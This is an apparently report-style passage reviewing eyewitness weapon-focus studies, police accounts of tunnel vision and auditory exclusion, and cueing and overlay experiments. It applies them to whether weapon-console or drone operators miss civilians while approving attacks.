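But threat probably contributes as well. Kim and colleagues (2014) varied threat and unusualness separately and found that each impaired memory. In some experiments, weapons also impaired memory more than unusual but harmless objects did, and Fawcett and colleagues found a stronger effect when the person used the weapon threateningly. However, in *The weapon focus effect in target-present and target-absent line-ups*, Erickson, Lampinen and Leding (2014) found that a weapon and a novel object both led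 witnesses to pick more innocent people from lineups without the culprit, which they attributed to novelty.

Laboratory comparisons favour unusualness over threat partly because experimenters can make an object as strange as they like but only mildly frightening. When Körner and colleagues showed people a robbery at knifepoint, viewers rated their own arousal below 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is presumably lower than a real victim's rating would be.

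A weapon does not seem to hold attention merely because it is a weapon. In *Oculomotor Examination of the Weapon Focus Effect*, Flowe, Hope and Hillstrom (2013) had people look towards or away from single objects that appeared off to the side, with no surrounding scene. An uncommon object engaged attention more than an ordinary one, but a gun did so in only one of two experiments.

### Failures to find the effect

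In *Revisiting the role of attention in the "weapon focus effect"*, Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2023) started with videos that had produced a large effect in the United States. Sixty-eight people in Germany watched a robber who held either a gun or a mobile phone. The viewers did not look at the gun significantly longer than at the phone, and they remembered the robber equally well. The researchers then turned the video into a slide show, as in the 1987 experiment. Viewers now looked more at the gun, but they looked at the robber just as much as before and remembered him just as well. A larger online experiment with the original videos also found no effect on memory.

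The American videos were in English, so the researchers had played them without sound in the two eye-tracking experiments. For their 2024 study, they made a new video in German. They chose conditions in which earlier studies had found the strongest effects, including a knife instead of a gun, a female robber, about 12 seconds of viewing and an immediate memory test. The robber carried a knife, a water bottle or a plunger, depending on the version. Each of the 162 participants watched one version while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

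| Average share of viewing time | Knife | Water bottle | Plunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber's head | 36.3% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| Robber's body | 13.7% | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| Object in her hand | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Victim | 18.9% | 17.2% | 20.2% |
| Everything else | 20.2% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| **Accuracy of details recalled** | 77.7% | 76.7% | 77.6% |

Viewers spent no more time looking at the knife than at the water bottle. But when the robber held the knife, they looked less at her face and more at her body. Körner and colleagues suggest that they were checking whether she was about to use it. For two brief moments as she demanded the money, viewers looked at the knife and the plunger about twice as much as at the bottle, but this only made up for earlier moments when they had looked more at the bottle.

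The researchers then showed the same videos online to 228 people. With sound, people who saw the bottle got 80.4% of details right, compared with 76.6% for the knife and 75.3% for the plunger, which is a classic weapon focus effect. Without sound, the groups did not differ significantly. The laboratory viewers had heard the same soundtrack and shown no effect, so sound alone cannot explain the result. Every other group across both experiments scored between 75% and 79%, and Körner and colleagues think the bottle group's high score may have been a fluke.

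The online viewers' ratings complicate the unusualness explanation. They rated each object's unusualness in that situation from 0 to 10, and those who heard the sound gave the knife 3.8, the bottle 8.7 and the plunger 9.8. If unusualness explained the effect, the knife should have harmed memory least, but with sound it did about as much harm as the plunger. However, viewers gave the ratings after a questionnaire that called the event a robbery, where a knife is normal, and the knife may have seemed stranger when the woman first walked in.

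The largest challenge to the effect, *Four (and a half) preregistered failures to replicate the weapon focus effect*, appeared in *Psychology, Public Policy, and Law* in February 2026. It reports five online experiments with 1,316 people in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for the result it gives. They used materials from studies that had found the effect, with knives and guns, male and female perpetrators, and students and non-students. No experiment found a significant weapon focus effect on descriptions or lineup identification, and in some, people remembered the armed person better.

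The failures to find an effect on descriptions are more informative than the failures on lineups. An experiment needs about 52 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.55, the size expected for descriptions, and Körner and colleagues had 54 per group in the laboratory. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, the size expected for lineups, requires about 930 per group. Even a single experiment with all 1,316 people, split evenly into two groups, would have missed an effect that small about a third of the time.

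The online setting may explain the 2026 failures, since people at home may watch less carefully, but it does not explain why Körner and colleagues found the effect online and failed to find it in the laboratory. Garrett, Dodson and colleagues (2025), however, report in *Persistence of the Verbal Overshadowing and Weapon-Focus Effects on Lineup Identification Performance* that the effect on lineups persists. The effect most likely occurs under some conditions but is smaller and less dependable than an average of 0.5 suggests. If journals were slower to publish failures than successes, the older averages would be too high.

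### An armed figure on a video feed

Suppose the operator in the cabin sees a man with a rifle step out of the vehicle while the person on foot is still at the edge of the frame. The operator needs to notice that person in time, and can safely forget details such as the colour of the armed man's jacket. The eyewitness studies mostly measured how well people later remembered the armed man. Memory is a different measure from noticing, because someone can notice a passer-by, take account of them and remember nothing about them an hour later.

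Körner and colleagues' gaze data are more useful here than their memory scores. The knife did not reduce the time people spent looking at the victim or the rest of the scene. This is mildly reassuring, but the victim was part of the action, and the video showed no one comparable to a bystander walking into the corner of the picture.

Witnesses also have no monitoring duty. The experimenters told viewers to pay attention to the video, but not what to look for. Operators know in advance that they have to look for civilians, and some evidence suggests that such knowledge helps. In 2006, Pickel and two colleagues found that students who had heard a lecture about weapon focus could largely overcome it. But an order to establish whether a man is armed can have the opposite effect. A rifle may be only a few pixels long on a drone feed, so the operator has to study the man's hands, and such close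 visual work can cause some tunneling by itself.

Expectation is probably the largest difference. Operators expect weapons on a military feed, and if unusualness causes the effect, a rifle on a battlefield should be no more distracting than a gun at a shooting range. The same rifle could still distract them at a wedding or in a market, where there are also more civilians to miss. Operators may also become so used to weapons that even an out-of-place one no longer distracts them, but this is a guess. Lough, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *The Influence of Prior Exposure to Weapons on the Weapon Focus Effect*, noted that few researchers had even examined whether gun owners differ from other witnesses.

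People look longer at an out-of-place object once they have found it, but the evidence that they find it sooner is mixed. The unusualness account therefore does not imply that a civilian among fighters will stand out.

The effect of a weapon may also depend on viewing time. In Körner and colleagues' experiment, most of the differences in gaze faded within seconds, and a 2024 study by Erickson and colleagues found that a weapon made witnesses' facial composites harder to recognise after 10 seconds of viewing but not after 30. If weapon focus occurs at all on weapon system displays, it would be most harmful when an operator switches to a new feed and must decide within ten seconds, rather than when the operator has followed an armed man for an hour and has had ample time to look elsewhere.

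## What police officers and soldiers report from shootings

Police officers who have shot someone usually believed that they or another person might die, whereas most participants in weapon focus experiments were never in danger. Many of these officers describe tunnel vision afterwards. Their accounts are valuable evidence about attention under real threat, but they are memories, and in most cases nobody can check them against what the officer was looking at.

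### Eighty officers and 113 shootings

The criminologist David Klinger interviewed 80 American officers about 113 incidents in which they had shot people. In *Police Officers' Perceptual Distortions During Lethal Force Situations*, Klinger and Brunson (2009) report that sounds seemed diminished in 82% of the cases and exceptionally loud in 20%. Officers had tunnel vision in 51% and saw things in heightened detail in 56%. Time seemed to slow down in 56% and to speed up in 23%.

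An officer can experience tunnel vision and heightened detail at the same time by seeing a small part of a scene very sharply. Officers' experiences also often changed during a shooting, so the same officer could report both faint and loud sounds.

Klinger's *Police Responses to Officer-Involved Shootings* (2001), an earlier account of the interviews, reports that officers feared for others in 60% of the shootings and for themselves in 41%. This makes the officers more like weapon operators than the volunteers in shock experiments are, because the volunteers feared only for themselves. But the officers were usually in danger too, so the figures do not show whether fear for others alone can cause tunnel vision.

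### Why the rates differ

Artwohl (2002) surveyed 157 officers in *Perceptual and Memory Distortion During Officer-Involved Shootings*, and 79% reported tunnel vision. She and Klinger also summarise earlier surveys, in which the rates range from 37% to 82%.

| Survey | Sample | Tunnel vision | Diminished sound | Heightened visual detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and Horn, 1986 | 86 officers | 37% | 51% | 18% |
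| Campbell, 1992 | 167 FBI agents | 44% | 42% | Not reported |
| Artwohl and Christensen, 1997 | 72 officers | 82% | 88% | 65% |
| Unnamed researchers, 1998 | 348 officers | 45% | 51% | 41% |
| Artwohl, 2002 | 157 officers | 79% | 84% | 71% |
| Klinger and Brunson, 2009 | 113 shootings | 51% | 82% | 56% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the 37% figure and about 6 for the 79% figure. The two highest rates come from Artwohl's work, and their samples may overlap.

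Timing is one likely reason for Artwohl's high rates. The 1998 researchers surveyed officers three to five days after a shooting, just before a mandatory debriefing. Artwohl told about two-thirds of her officers to wait until after a group debriefing, typically two to four weeks after the shooting, because many did not realise what they had missed until they heard the evidence. This is sensible, but officers who have just heard colleagues describe tunnel vision may also be more willing to say they had it.

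The samples differ as well. Klinger started with officers he knew and asked them to suggest others, because he thought officers would speak more openly with someone a colleague trusted. As a result, his sample had many members of tactical teams, and 37 of the 113 shootings happened during tactical operations. He also asked separately about the moments before and during firing, so officers had two chances to report each distortion. He then went through their answers with them and corrected the form with their permission. One officer remembered only during this review that they had clearly seen the hairs on a suspect's arm standing up.

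The reported rate of tunnel vision may depend most on how the answer options are worded. Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *A Reasonable Officer*, put 122 Canadian officers through a simulated shooting and then gave them a questionnaire adapted from Artwohl's. Officers rated their tunnel vision rather than answering yes or no: 12.4% reported none, 24.8% very little, 45.5% some, and 17.4% "to a great extent". The rate is therefore 88%, 63% or 17%, depending on whether a researcher counts any tunnel vision, at least some, or only tunnel vision "to a great extent".

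### Soldiers in combat

There is much less evidence on soldiers than on police officers. *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training*, a review of stress and police learning, draws on military studies that tested memory after extreme events such as mock prisoner-of-war exercises. These studies consistently found that stress impaired memory, but a mock interrogation is very different from a firefight. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* discusses both soldiers and police, but covers training rather than battle.

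The police figures can't fill this gap, because the officers in Klinger's study faced a single suspect in 89 of the 113 cases, whereas soldiers may fight several opponents for hours, with explosions and heavy weapons nearby.

### Why officers may not hear gunshots

Police trainers call the loss of sound "auditory exclusion." One officer told Artwohl that only the recoil showed that the gun was working.

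A likely cause is inattentional deafness, the auditory equivalent of inattentional blindness. Neither requires fear. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment in which Macdonald and Lavie played an unexpected tone during a visual task. When the task was easy, 21 of 28 people reported the tone, but only 7 did when the task was demanding.

Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, asked people to listen for a tone while they searched a display. In four experiments, people were worse at detecting the tone when the search was harder. This remained true when the tone came on half the trials and when people answered the question about the tone before giving their search response, so neither surprise nor forgetting the tone while responding to the search explains the result.

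Even a simple visual task can reduce sensitivity to a tone. *Visual Task Demands and the Auditory Mismatch Negativity* describes a version in which people look for an X or an N in a ring of six letters. The search is easy if the other letters are small Os and harder if they are letters such as H, K and M. The harder search is enough to reduce sensitivity, and examining a blurred figure on a drone feed is probably at least as demanding.

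Brain recordings suggest that a demanding visual task interferes with the processing of sound, not just with people's willingness to report it. In *Auditory Figure-Ground Segregation Is Impaired by High Visual Load*, such a task weakened the brain's response to patterns of sound, and in a separate experiment people were worse at detecting them. However, *The unnoticed zoo* reports that Murphy and colleagues failed in four experiments to produce inattentional deafness with a demanding listening task, so the effect may depend on which sense is busy.

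Missing a brief tone is also much more plausible than missing a gunshot at arm's length, so these experiments do not prove that attention alone can keep someone from hearing a gunshot. They are better evidence that an operator could miss a quiet radio call, as pilots sometimes miss cockpit alarms.

Gunfire can also reduce hearing by affecting the ear itself. This hearing loss can persist after the shooting and makes sounds harder to hear even when a person is listening for them. Auditory exclusion, by contrast, can begin before anyone fires and should end when attention returns to the sound. If the first shot dulled an officer's hearing, that officer could truthfully report diminished sound, so the 82% may include cases of hearing loss as well as auditory exclusion.

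The officer who relied on the recoil also reported no ringing in the ears afterwards. This suggests that the diminished sound came from attention rather than injury, but only a hearing test could rule injury out. An operator in a quiet cabin is not exposed to gunfire, so the police rates for diminished sound could overstate the problem there.

### What researchers measured in simulated shootings

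In Baldwin and colleagues' scenario, a man held a knife to his own throat, threw it down, and later drew a gun and fired. The officers knew they would receive an electric shock if a shot hit them. Their heart rates peaked at an average of about 150 beats per minute, but their scores for perceptual and cognitive distortions were not significantly related to heart rate. A report of tunnel vision is therefore a poor guide to how aroused an officer was.

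Eye tracking complicates the survey findings. Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze Control and Tactical Decision-Making Under Stress in Active-Duty Police Officers*, studied 44 officers who responded to a staged car crash in which an angry driver eventually fired at them. They used the gaze data to sort the officers into efficient and inefficient scanners. The efficient group looked at fewer places for longer, and about 85% of them returned fire, compared with 50% of the inefficient group.

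The weaker group moved their eyes more, rather than simply staring at the gunman, and spent the most time on the suspect's truck, which the researchers had included as an irrelevant distraction. Officers whose heart rates rose more during the emergency drive tended to scan more on arrival (r = 0.43). This looks more like the loss of goal-directed attention that attentional control theory predicts than like tunnel vision.

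The study had no calm version of the scenario, so it cannot show that stress caused the poor scanning. The efficient group was also more likely to have had tactical training (72% compared with 53%) and had been awake for about an hour less. Returning fire is a useful measure of whether an officer recognised an attack, but a weapon operator must also recognise when to hold fire.

In *The eyes have it!* (2024), Murray and colleagues compared the officers' gaze with footage from their chest-mounted cameras. The officers looked directly at 80.5% of six planned events, such as a woman getting out of the truck and the suspect fetching his gun, while the cameras captured only 66.2%. On the whole, then, the officers did not have tunnel vision, although looking at an event does not guarantee noticing it. Force Science, which runs police training courses, supported both studies and has an interest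 in how investigators judge officers.

Officers can also concentrate their gaze out of habit during a shooting. Huhta, Di Nota and colleagues (2022), in *Experience-Dependent Effects to Situational Awareness in Police Officers*, showed photographs of staged confrontations to 23 trainees and 11 experienced officers. The experienced officers looked at people's hands earlier than the least experienced trainees did, and spent less time looking at the surroundings than either group of trainees. Nobody was under threat, so fear could not have caused the difference. The evidence is preliminary because the data on viewing time came from only 7 of the 13 photographs and the overall interaction was barely significant (p = 0.049). Huhta and colleagues also cite research in which officers under high threat blinked more and turned away from the target, which is nearly the opposite of fixating on it.

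Marlatte, Di Nota and Andersen (2025), in *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance during—and memory following—simulated police encounters*, tested what 57 officers remembered from two short scenarios. Instructors questioned the officers immediately afterwards. In one scenario, a man was taking a knife from a woman who had cut her wrists. In the other, a homeowner with a crowbar was fighting a burglar.

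| What officers recalled or understood | Share of officers |
|---|---|
| The knife | 100% |
| The crowbar | 97.7% |
| The voice of a woman hiding nearby | 77.8% |
| A backpack at the edge of the scene | 31.7% |
| That the man with the knife was helping the woman | 52.5% |
| Which man was the homeowner | 57.8% |

The backpack result resembles tunnel vision, but the backpack was also less important than the weapon, and the officers may have seen it and forgotten it. The last two rows are more worrying for weapon operators, because nearly everyone remembered the weapon, yet almost half misunderstood who was holding it or why. An operator could likewise see an armed man and not realise that he was defending his home.

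The two large simulations produced conflicting results on stress and mistaken shootings. Baldwin and colleagues found more lethal-force errors among officers with stronger stress responses, while Marlatte and colleagues found fewer among officers with higher heart rates. Marlatte and colleagues' result is based on only eight errors, seven of them in the knife scenario. Neither study supports using heart rate to decide whether an operator is fit to approve an attack.

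### The claim that stress removes 70% of the visual field

In a book excerpt published in *Blue Line*, a Canadian police magazine, Taylor Clark claims that tunnel vision can shrink a person's visual field by up to 70%. Clark attributes this to "studies" but names none. The figure appears in a discussion of Artwohl's survey, but she asked officers whether they had tunnel vision and did not measure how much of their visual field they lost. A primary study may exist, but without one to examine, there is no basis for treating the figure as a measurement.

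It is also unclear whether the 70% refers to the area of the visual field or its width. If a circular field loses 70% of its area, it is still about 55% as wide as before. If it loses 70% of its width, only 9% of the area remains.

Even the more extreme reading would not explain every miss at a console. Two eyes together cover roughly 180 degrees horizontally, and 30% of that is 54 degrees. A screen 60 centimetres wide spans about 50 degrees when viewed from 65 centimetres away. An operator looking at its centre would still have the full width of the drone video in view, including the person at the edge of the frame, though perhaps not the second display.

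The claim has already affected training. According to *Blue Line*, some police departments teach officers to sidestep quickly when facing an attacker, in the hope that the attacker will lose sight of them. An officer who relied on this would be taking a serious risk based on a number whose source has not been traced.

### Memory, legal stakes and training

People can sincerely describe a distortion that did not happen at the time. *Blue Line* recounts a test by the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who had volunteers fall backwards from a tower into a net while trying to read a number that flashed too quickly to read normally. If fear slowed perception, they should have been able to read it, but they could not. Their sense of slow motion probably arose in their memory of the fall. The same could be true of some reports of tunnel vision, because an officer who remembers only the gun may conclude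 that they saw nothing else.

In Artwohl's survey, 21% of officers remembered something that had not happened or had happened very differently. One watched a video that disproved his memory and said the memory still felt more real than the video. Marlatte and colleagues found that officers who had wrongly shot someone in a scenario later remembered less about it. They suggest that distress after the mistake impaired recall. If so, a gap in an officer's account may partly reflect distress after the shooting.

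Officers have a legal reason to report distortions. American courts judge police use of force from the viewpoint of a "reasonable officer" at the scene, and Klinger and Brunson argue that these judgments should allow for distorted perception. An officer who failed to see that a man's hands were empty is in a better legal position if tunnel vision is normal. But legal stakes can also make officers hide symptoms. Several told Klinger they had lied to mental health professionals because they feared their answers would reach their superiors. Klinger's interviews were confidential, which reduced both pressures but may not have removed them.

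Training can also influence the reports. Artwohl notes that many officers have learned to scan their surroundings to compensate for tunnel vision, so they know the term before they fire at anyone. They may then use it to describe ordinary concentration. The surveys would be more informative if they also asked officers about demanding work without danger, such as a difficult driving test, because some people might report tunnel vision after that too.

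A weapon console can record everything it displayed, and an eye tracker can record where the operator looked. Investigators rarely have such records for police shootings. They should ask weapon operators to describe what they saw before mentioning tunnel vision, and then compare the answers with the recordings.

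## Warnings missed because of target cueing, overlays and display changes

An operator who misses a civilian during an attack may have been frightened, or may have been looking where the display directed them. In experiments with arrows, boxes and superimposed instruments, people who faced no danger did well on their main task but missed important things nearby. The fake dive produced much the same pattern. Before blaming fear for a missed warning, an investigator has to ask how often a calm operator would have missed it on the same display.

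### How long is too long

Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander defined attentional tunneling in 2009 as attending to one channel of information, hypothesis or task for longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting the others. The definition does not mention emotion. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005), Wickens reviewed four conditions that produce tunneling in aviation: head-up displays, compelling three-dimensional displays, fault management, and complacency about automation.

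Whether a long look at the vehicle is a mistake depends on the expected loss from neglecting the edge of the frame. Suppose ten more seconds of watching the vehicle are worth 5 points to the operator, and overlooking a civilian would lose 1,000 points. If there is a 2% chance that a civilian will enter the frame in that time, the expected loss is 20 points, and the operator should look away from the vehicle. On an empty desert road, the chance might be 0.1%, which would reduce the expected loss to 1 point and make the same long look sensible. An eye tracker can measure how long the look lasts, but the probability and the loss have to be estimated from other information.

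People can also tunnel on a hypothesis while still scanning the display. An operator who has decided that an aircraft is hostile might check its speed, heading and distance but never consider whether its altitude is typical of an airliner.

### A tank beside a nuclear device

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested 16 people, half of them military, in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines through glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. They also had to press a button whenever a bar on the display grew past a mark. An arrow cued all the tanks, half the mines and none of the soldiers. It pointed towards the target and turned into a lock-on symbol when the target came into view.

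On 10% of trials, the terrain also contained a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had a cue, but it contrasted more strongly with the background than the other targets did, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

People found nearly all the tanks and soldiers, but they missed the device 28% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and 47% of the time when it was near a cued tank (p = 0.002). If they would also have missed 28% near the tanks without a cue, the cue caused about 40% of the misses there (19 of every 47). In a 1999 journal article, the same researchers reported two experiments in which cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from the unexpected one.

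The 1998 comparison has two weaknesses. The cued target was always a tank and the uncued one always a soldier, so differences between the two objects could have affected the result. Each trial also ended when the person reported one target. Uncued soldiers took longer to find than cued tanks, which gave people more time to come across the device. Devices near soldiers also took longer to find than devices near tanks, so people probably found some of them late in searches that a cue would have cut short. The cue may therefore have made people miss the device by ending the search early, as well as by holding their attention.

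An operator who approves an attack at a weapon console stops looking for reasons to refuse it. If most warnings are missed because operators stop looking too early, requiring a second look before approval might prevent many of the misses. It would help less when an operator cannot stop attending to the cueing box.

The device was also less surprising than a civilian might be. Participants knew it existed, and it appeared in one trial in ten, whereas an operator might watch a hundred vehicles without seeing a bystander near any of them.

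### The objects a cue lets people skip

Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a dissertation from Colorado State University, describes a standard model of search that helps explain the cost. If people inspect objects one at a time and stop when they find the target, their average search time is

*a* + *tN*/2,

where *N* is the number of objects, *t* is the time needed to inspect and reject each one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A cue that is always right reduces this to *a* + *t*. With 20 objects in a drone video, half a second per object and one second to respond, the operator needs 6 seconds without a cue and 1.5 seconds with one.

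An unaided operator would have spent the extra 4.5 seconds looking at other objects. In a random search, each of those objects has an even chance of being inspected before the target, so the operator would inspect the person on the road about half the time. An operator who goes straight to the marked vehicle would never inspect that person. Slower searching therefore gives bystanders some unintended protection.

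Real searches are not fully orderly, because conspicuous objects attract attention early. This may be why participants in Yeh and colleagues' study found about half of the devices even when a cued tank was nearby.

Warden ran three experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset, and moving scenes in virtual reality. People looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected, high-priority target, which was never cued. Cues made the search more efficient in all three experiments, but people also tended to follow wrong cues, which is called automation bias. Warden found only a trend towards tunneling for the high-priority target, so the size of this effect is less certain than it appeared from the 1998 result.

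Automation bias and tunneling would lead to different kinds of mistaken attack. An operator with automation bias approves an attack on the wrong vehicle because the software has put a box around it. An operator who tunnels may target the right vehicle but overlook a child walking past it. Better recognition software would reduce the first kind of error but might increase the second.

In Yeh and Wickens's *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. They detected more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were less reliable, presumably because they had learned to keep looking. Yeh and Wickens's journal article, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), used the same two levels of reliability with 16 military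 personnel who piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft, a task close to a drone operator's job. According to Warden, cues improved performance in that study too, but people found the less expected targets more slowly and less accurately than the expected ones.

Making targeting software less accurate would be a bad way to protect bystanders. If the software marked 40 vehicles with 75% accuracy, 10 marks would be wrong. An operator who caught nine of them would still approve one attack on the wrong vehicle.

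### Symbols over the view ahead

A head-up display projects flight data onto glass in front of the pilot, who can read it without looking down. In 1980, a simulator study by Fischer, Haines and Price raised the concern that the symbols could stop pilots noticing events outside, and later researchers confirmed the problem. *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) describes studies in which pilots using these displays reacted late to obstacles on the runway or did not notice them at all. The obstacles were in the pilots' forward view, so a loss of cues at the edge of vision is unlikely to explain these failures.

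They also mention a real accident in which a military pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. The investigators thought excessive brightness and too many symbols had probably made the pilot fixate on the display, and their report named this as a contributing factor.

A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that pilots performed better overall with head-up displays than with instruments lower in the cockpit. They detected events slightly less well with head-up displays during landing, but not in other phases of flight, and the difference was statistically significant only for unexpected events. Wickens and Yeh (2018) cite this analysis in *Display Compellingness*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and conclude that the advantages of head-up displays far outweigh the disadvantages.

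The increase in missed events was larger in seven experiments with synthetic vision, a computer-drawn picture of the terrain ahead, combined with a "highway in the sky" that showed pilots where to fly. Occasionally an unexpected hazard appeared outside, such as a blimp that was not on any of the instruments. Pilots missed 52% of these hazards with synthetic vision and 28% in the comparison condition, although they generally followed the flight path better with synthetic vision.

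In a simulator experiment by Wickens and Ververs, extra information on a display made pilots worse at detecting other aircraft and changes in their instructions, whether the display was head-up or lower. Pilots detected both better with the head-up display. The researchers found little evidence that pilots' attention stayed fixed at the distance of the symbols. It seemed to move between tasks, such as controlling the aircraft and looking for traffic. This is closer to the view that narrowing follows priority than to the idea of a shrinking field of view.

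Similar problems could arise on drone video, where the target box, altitude and battery level may all be drawn over the picture. The symbols would partly hide a person walking behind them, so an operator could miss the person even while paying attention.

### Changes during a glance away

People usually notice a change because it causes a flicker or movement that attracts their eyes. If they are looking elsewhere at that moment, they have to compare what they see now with what they remember. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change, even a large one, in such conditions.

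Weapon console operators constantly work under these conditions. Suppose an operator checks the track display for 2 seconds in every 20. If a track changes at a random moment, there is a 90% chance that the operator is looking at something else. When the operator looks back, the display may show 34,000 feet where it showed 9,000, with nothing on the screen to mark the number as new.

In 2004, DiVita and colleagues demonstrated change blindness in people managing critical events on a combat information display. Durlach argued the same year that change blindness should influence how monitoring systems are designed and how their operators are trained. Change blindness and the extra memory load it involves don't depend on fear, but worry could make the problem worse by taking up working memory.

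Change blindness may also not show up in the usual records. The console log would show that the correct altitude was on the screen, and the eye tracker might show that the operator looked at it before and after it changed. An investigator would need to ask whether the operator knew the earlier value. Keeping the old value beside the new one for a minute could make operators less dependent on memory, but it would also clutter the display.

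### The SEEV model

Wickens and his colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people will look when they monitor several sources of information. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the equation is

*P*(*A*) = *sS* − *efEF* + *exEx* + *vV*.

*P*(*A*) is the tendency to look at area *A*. *S* is how much the area stands out, *EF* is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, *Ex* is how often the person expects new information there, and *V* is how much that information matters. The lowercase letters are weights for each factor. An area's predicted share of looking is its score divided by the total for all areas.

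The example console uses the following made-up ratings, with every weight set to 1. The box raises the vehicle's salience from 1 to 5 and changes nothing else.

| Area | *S* | *EF* | *Ex* | *V* | Share without a box | Share with a box | Share from *Ex* and *V* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 (5 with a box) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 36% | 45% | 35% |
| Edge of the video frame | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 24% | 21% | 26% |
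| Aircraft's altitude | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| "Hostile" label | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 17% | 13% |

The last column leaves out salience and effort, which are poor reasons for choosing where to look, so it gives a rough standard for how an operator should divide their attention. Without the box, the vehicle gets almost exactly the share it should. The box raises that share to 10 points above the standard and reduces the time spent on the edge of the frame and the altitude, although neither has become less important.

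The box can also raise expectancy if operators learn that marked vehicles usually do something worth seeing. Raising the vehicle's *Ex* from 3 to 5 along with its salience would increase its share to 48%.

If an operator has hardly ever seen a civilian near a target, expectancy (*Ex*) for the edge of the frame falls, and checking the edge less often counts as correct under the model. A designer therefore has to make a moral judgment about how bad a missed civilian would be, and give the edge a high value to reflect it.

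The model predicts where operators look, so it does not cover cases where an operator looks at the person but fails to notice them. It also has no term for threat. A researcher who wants to include threat has to decide which of the existing terms it changes, and that decision determines how the effects of fear and a target box would combine.

### Combining threat with a target box

Danger might make the vehicle more important to the operator. If that raised its value by 2 points, the box would still add 4 points of salience, and the two effects would add up. But if anxiety strengthens stimulus-driven attention, as in attentional control theory, danger would raise the weight *s* instead. Doubling *s* would raise the box's contribution from 4 points to 8, so the effects would multiply. They would probably also multiply under arousal-biased competition, because the box gives the vehicle more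 priority for arousal to amplify.

A third possibility is that the box already holds so much of the operator's attention that fear causes no further misses. Investigators would then find frightened operators and missed civilians in the same attacks, even though calm operators would have missed the same civilians.

Yeh and colleagues' results can illustrate each possibility. Suppose threat alone raised misses from 28% to 40%, a figure invented for this example.

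| Condition | Misses |
|---|---|
| No cue, no threat | 28% |
| Cue only | 47% |
| Threat only (assumed) | 40% |
| Both, if they merely coincide | 47% |
| Both, if the effects add | 59% |
| Both, if the effects multiply | 67% |

None of the cueing experiments described above tried to frighten participants, so they cannot show which of the last three rows is right. The closest evidence concerns workload. Wickens and Ververs describe a 1991 study by Larish and Wickens in which head-up displays narrowed pilots' attention when workload was particularly high. The researchers speculated that the pilots had become fixated on the symbols, which interrupted their scanning for rare events such as a wind-shear alert. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, also reports that the added demands of an interactive task affected how people performed with unreliable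 cues. These results suggest that a display can do more harm when workload is already high, but threat may not have the same effect. In Stanković and colleagues' shark-film experiment, anxious people searched a demanding display about as well as calm ones.

The combined effect of the box and the threat probably depends on where the danger is, so a single rule is unlikely to cover every case. If the boxed vehicle is firing on the patrol, both draw attention to it, and their effects could well multiply. If the gunfire comes from a building across the road, the threat may draw the operator's eyes away from the box and towards the person on foot.

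An experiment to settle the question would have four conditions, with and without a box and with and without threat. If each volunteer were shown only one unexpected person, the researchers would need about 510 volunteers per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing coincidence from addition at the miss rates above, and about 1,100 per condition to distinguish addition from multiplication. Showing each volunteer a few unexpected people would reduce these numbers.

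### Remedies and what they cost

Removing the box would make operators search more slowly again, and some, such as those on a patrol under fire, may not have the time. Warden cites earlier work in which perfect cues in a headset saved people an average of 3.28 seconds per search and reduced their errors.

A less precise cue is a compromise between search speed and the chance of noticing a bystander. Suppose the software draws a large ring around 6 of the 20 objects in the video instead of a tight box around one. Under the same search model, the operator takes an average of 2.5 seconds to find the target, one second longer than with the box and 3.5 seconds less than with no cue. A bystander inside the ring has an even chance of being inspected before the operator finds the target, but the larger cue doesn't help a bystander outside it.

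Warden cites research by Greenwood and Parasuraman that supports part of this reasoning. People responded more slowly to cues that marked a larger area, but those cues worked better than small ones when cueing was unreliable. Software that often makes mistakes might therefore be better suited to a ring than to a tight box, which suits software that is nearly always right about the target. The tight box puts the bystander in more danger however reliable the software is.

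Moving the cue to a separate screen keeps the main view clear. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one, and Wickens and Yeh report that the helmet-mounted display slightly impaired the detection of unexpected events. However, a separate screen requires more looking back and forth. This drawback could outweigh the benefit for a weapon operator who already divides their time between video and a track display, because they may miss a change on the video each time they look away.

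Designers can also attach symbols to the scene, so that they move with the objects they describe. In the 1998 experiment, people found more of the devices near soldiers when the symbols were attached to the terrain than when the symbols were fixed on the display (p = 0.05). But they were less accurate at telling friendly targets from enemy ones, and the military participants took 0.6 seconds longer to do so. A box on drone video usually follows the vehicle already, so most operators would gain little from this change.

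Dimming the less important symbols looks more promising. Wickens and Ververs found that it reduced the harm that extra information did to pilots' detection of other aircraft. However, dim symbols are hard to read. In another of their experiments, pilots generally followed instructions better with the lower display, which the researchers attributed to its stronger contrast. On the example console, a designer could safely dim the battery level, but dimming the altitude would make the "hostile" label stand out even more.

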